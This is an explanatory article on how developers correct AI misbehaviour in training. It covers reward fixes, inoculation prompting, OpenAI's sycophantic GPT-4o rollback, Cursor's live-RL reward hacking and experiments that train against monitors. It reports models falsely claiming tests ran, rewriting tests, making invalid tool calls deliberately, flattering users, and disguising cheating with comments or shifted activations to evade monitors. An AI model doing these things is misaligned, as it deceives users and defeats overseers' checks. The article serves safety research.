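Test cases show whether a model still misbehaves, but they don't change the model. Suppose a coding agent sometimes tells users all the tests passed when it never ran them. Its developer can change the agent's instructions, train it on corrected examples, penalise false reports during training, or find and fix what taught the agent to make them. Any of these can reduce the number of cases a monitor flags, but that number can also fall while much of the misbehavior continues.

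### Instructions, examples and rewards

The quickest correction is a new line in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before every conversation. The developer might write "Never report a test result without running the test." The change takes effect at once and is easy to undo. But the model's weights stay the same, and the model may follow the instruction less reliably during a long task. When OpenAI investigated misbehavior by its long-running agent, it found that its models were worse at retaining instructions over long runs.

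The developer takes trajectories in which the agent falsely reported running tests, replaces the last message with "I haven't run the tests", and trains the model to produce the corrected message, much as a driving company relabels a clip. The agent may then be honest about tests but still claim to have read a file it never opened, because no example covered files.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same request, and a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward. Training makes the high-scoring replies more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The developer can lower the reward whenever a monitor flags a false report.

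The developer can also look for the reward that encouraged false reports. If the agent earned a point whenever its final message said the tests passed, a false report earned as much as a true one. The developer can fix this by awarding the point only when the log shows that the tests ran and passed. Researchers call behavior that earns reward through such a loophole "reward hacking."

Sometimes an agent misbehaves because it lacks a skill. An agent that can't tell its own files from the user's will keep deleting the wrong ones, however heavily its developer penalizes it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that agents trained to undo their own changes while leaving the user's work alone did much better in tests than earlier models. OpenAI also trained its long-running model to remember instructions, and reports that the model then behaved well over longer runs, though it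 gives no figures.

Developers can add an instruction during training and remove it afterwards, a method called inoculation prompting. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this on two small models solving arithmetic puzzles, which could cheat by tampering with the check on their answers. Both models cheated in nearly every attempt when the prompt included the instruction, but the cheating almost disappeared when the researchers removed it. Training had apparently tied the cheating to the instruction. The models could still cheat, though, and a user's request that happened to resemble the instruction might bring the behavior back.

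### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 used the browser to do arithmetic and passed this off as searching. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as a form of reward hacking, which means that the model learned it from the reward. OpenAI's report on deployment simulation doesn't describe the faulty reward, but a hypothetical example shows how one could work. Suppose a grader gives extra credit for using the browser, because answers based on a search tend to be more accurate. Typing 17% of 2,340 into the browser would then earn the same credit as a proper search.

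Penalizing the model for doing arithmetic in the browser would leave the extra credit for searching in place, and the model might start running pointless searches to get it. If the grader gave credit only when the answer used something the search had returned, neither behavior would earn credit.

Calculator hacking became at least 96% rarer between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, judging by the rates that Williams and colleagues measured. Using a broader measure of deception, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of live traffic, significantly less often than GPT-5.1. The discussion of that figure doesn't link the improvement to any particular change in training, so it doesn't let us tell how much a repaired reward contributed.

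The rate of calculator hacking had more than tripled by GPT-5.4. Later training may have introduced a similar loophole, or people may have asked GPT-5.4 to do more arithmetic, which would raise the rate even if the model responded to each request as before. Giving GPT-5.4 and the earlier model the same arithmetic requests, in the software that ChatGPT uses, would help separate these explanations.

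### How user ratings made GPT-4o flatter people

In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward when training an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and this made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

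The new reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor replies that agree with them. The update also changed the model's use of memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

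An invented example shows how several small changes can have a sudden effect. A user asks about her plan to quit her job and sell hand-painted umbrellas, and the two rewards score two possible replies:

| Reply | Main reward | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank about the risks | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

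Training favors the frank reply when ratings count for less than 37.5% of the total, and the enthusiastic reply when they count for more. Several changes might each keep the ratings' share below this threshold when tested alone, but push it above the threshold when combined.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its standard behavior tests generally looked good, and none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares it with the old one, users seemed to like the new version. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so this one was likely to share the reward's bias. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this "the wrong call".

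OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April. It watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI at first blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback, and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It later began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems, even if testers' impressions are the only evidence. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI did not publish how often either version was sycophantic, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the rollback removed.

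### Training on live use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, continually trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version every five hours. It collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs tests to check that the new version isn't significantly worse.

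The rule that turns a reaction into a reward can be simple. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an experiment with a code-completion tool in which pressing Tab to accept a suggestion counts as a success, and making another edit or not pressing Tab within ten seconds counts as a failure. A programmer who spends 12 seconds checking a good suggestion before accepting it would therefore train the model to avoid such suggestions.

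In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, live training increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These measures are useful, but a user may keep a buggy edit because she hasn't noticed the bug.

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking. In one, Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then began to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 point and failure loses 1, an attempt with a 20% chance of success averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, while a discarded example loses nothing. Cursor fixed the reward by counting invalid calls as failures.

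Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Questions are helpful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer an incentive to stop asking. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder in live use, because real users want their work done and will react if it isn't. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That condition may well not hold. Programmers soon notice an agent that keeps asking questions, but the users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the flattering model.

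Frequent updates also leave little time to measure rare failures. By the rule of three, a developer needs 300,000 sessions without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 100,000. If a new version arrives every five hours, those sessions may be spread over many versions.

### When a monitor's verdict becomes the reward

Cursor's rewards came from users, but a developer can also base rewards on a monitor's flags. Training then reduces the number of flags, which can happen because the model misbehaves less or because it misbehaves in ways the monitor doesn't recognise.

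Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 episodes and its monitor flags 80 of them. Training against the monitor then stops the misbehavior in 50 of the 80 and changes it in the other 30 to forms the monitor misses. The agent still misbehaves as before in the 20 episodes that the monitor never flagged.

| Hypothetical episodes of misbehavior | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 80 | 0 |
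| Missed by the monitor | 20 | 50 |
| True total | 100 | 50 |

The measured count falls to zero, but the true count is 50. The training has halved the misbehavior but made the monitor useless for finding the rest. Watching for longer doesn't help. The rule of three can allow for missed cases if the monitor still catches a known share of them, but here that share has fallen from 80% to zero.

A common form of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows why even a small gap in a monitor matters. It compares each attempt at a task with the model's other attempts at the same task:

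advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training increases an attempt's probability more when its advantage is higher, and decreases it when the advantage is negative. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard programming problem. Twelve fail without cheating and earn a reward of 0.5 each because the code runs. The other four rewrite the tests so that any code passes, and earn 3 each. Without a monitor, each of these four has an advantage of about 1.7.

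Now suppose a monitor catches three of the four cheating attempts and reduces their reward to zero. It misses the fourth, which contains a comment that makes the rewritten tests look harmless, so that attempt still earns 3. Because it is now the only attempt with a high reward, its advantage rises to 3.7, and training reinforces it more than twice as strongly as it would without the monitor.

### Experiments with monitors in training

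OpenAI reported evidence of this hazard in March 2025, after penalising a model when a monitor found signs of reward hacking in its visible reasoning. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) summarise the lesson in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*: such a penalty can fail to stop the hacking and lead the model to obscure its reasoning. That is a serious drawback, since METR relied on written reasoning to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

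Training may make a model's reasoning less revealing even when the reasoning is not part of the reward. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) describes research in which supervising only a model's output had this effect, which carried over to other tasks.

Wong and colleagues studied how a model learns to evade a monitor. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems whose tests it could overwrite, and ran each version of the experiment ten times. One monitor was a larger language model that judged the code, and another was a classifier that read the small model's activations. When the researchers subtracted reward for each flag, most runs with either monitor still ended in reward hacking.

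When trained against the language-model judge, the model learned to make its cheating look legitimate. It added an explanation after the code in 29% of its hacks, compared with 5% without a monitor, and the share with printed, labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. When trained against the classifier, the model first settled on kinds of cheating that the classifier had always recognised poorly. Later, its activations also shifted, so that the classifier scored the same text as less suspicious. This is a warning for developers who hope to rely on activations as written reasoning becomes less informative.

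A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would suppress hacking. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that gave the wrong verdict at random 10% or 30% of the time. These suppressed hacking at least as well as the realistic monitors, even when the realistic ones were initially as accurate or more so. A model can't learn to exploit random mistakes, but it can learn to write reassuring comments if they consistently mislead the monitor.

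Other results were more encouraging. The researchers trained a classifier on the outputs of three earlier runs, and it suppressed hacking when they repeated those runs and when they changed the order of the training data. With the changed order, though, the activations shifted about as much as they had with the original classifier. A developer who measured only the amount of hacking would not have noticed that the model was learning to evade the monitor. In two other tasks, giving medical advice and writing short biographies, some of the improved monitors brought bad behavior back down to its level before training.

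The experiments show that a penalty can work and that its design matters. For example, heavier or more frequent penalties suppressed hacking better but also taught evasion more often. The experiments used a four-billion-parameter model that answered without written reasoning, so they can't show how often a much stronger agent would evade its monitors.

### Checks that stay out of training

Developers can protect themselves by keeping a second monitor whose verdicts never affect the reward. Suppose this monitor catches 70% of every kind of misbehavior in the earlier example. It would flag 70 episodes before training and 35 afterwards, correctly showing that half of the misbehavior remains.

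The second monitor has to make different mistakes from the first. If reassuring comments fool it too, it might catch only three of the 30 disguised episodes, along with 14 of the 20 others. It would then flag 17 episodes, and the misbehavior would appear to have fallen by 76%. A monitor built on a different model, or one that checks files and databases instead of reading messages, is less likely to share that weakness.

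A separate monitor can also become less reliable if a developer repeatedly uses it to choose between versions of a model. If a company trains 50 versions and releases the one with the fewest flags from the second monitor, it has selected for versions that evade that monitor, even though it never used the monitor's verdicts in a reward. The company would need another check that played no part in the choice, such as people reading a random sample of episodes.

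Monitors can also lose accuracy for other reasons. OpenAI measured GPT-5.2's deception rate with monitors that read the model's reasoning, and later found this reasoning somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5's. The measured rate was only slightly lower than GPT-5's, so missed deception could explain some or all of the difference.

Held-out test cases are another safeguard if they differ enough from the training cases. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompt injection, in which an email or tool result contains instructions meant to hijack the model. GPT-5.2 scored almost perfectly, but the test cases came from the same data as the training cases. OpenAI warned that the result doesn't measure resistance to new attacks.

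Held-out cases should also cover situations where the original failure didn't occur. GPT-5.2 deceived less often on the kinds of prompts that had led earlier models to deceive. But when OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, GPT-5.2 invented an answer more often than earlier models did. Some prompts required the answer to be only a number, and the model followed that instruction instead of pointing out that the image was missing.

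Fixing the cause of cheating reduces the need to catch every case. In the programming experiment, Wong and colleagues estimated that cheating would score an average of 0.8 points under a monitor that was right 90% of the time and made only random mistakes, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. They also found that adding easier problems to the training reduced cheating, with or without a monitor. An honest attempt at an easier problem is more likely to succeed, so there is less to gain from rewriting the tests.

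### Ten known failures in small models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce misbehavior beyond the tests used to develop those methods. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten failures in small open models, working on one failure at a time. The failures included deception, sycophancy, prompt injection and reward hacking.

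Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, train the small model for about half an hour, receive its scores on three to five tests and try again. It never saw the test questions, and it couldn't train the small model to copy a stronger one. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

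A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 60%. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

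The gains generalised. For all ten failures, the method with the highest overall score also improved the small model's result on a held-out test hidden from the agents. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, an automated audit that uses varied scenarios to provoke misbehavior, models trained with these methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison. Petri is the least biased of these checks, because the researchers had used the held-out test to choose which leading methods to examine further. When agents worked with only one test, the improvement did not generalise, which suggests that a developer should build several different tests for a failure before training it away.

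The agents' methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the humans made proposals. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. The researchers running the study caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods and excluded them. Most often, an agent had resubmitted the same method to get a luckier score.

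Chen and colleagues then tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% in a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet had been trying to raise this same score, so the 65% doesn't show how well the correction would generalise.

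The researchers did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the way many agents acquire their skills. They also chose failures that existing tests can measure quickly. Rare failures are much harder to work on this way. If an agent deletes the wrong folder once in 100,000 tasks, a developer would need about a million runs to see ten cases, and 150 million to compare 150 methods. Chen and colleagues suggest that better estimates of rare risks, such as those Angell and colleagues obtain with importance sampling, could give automated researchers a measure to improve without so many runs.
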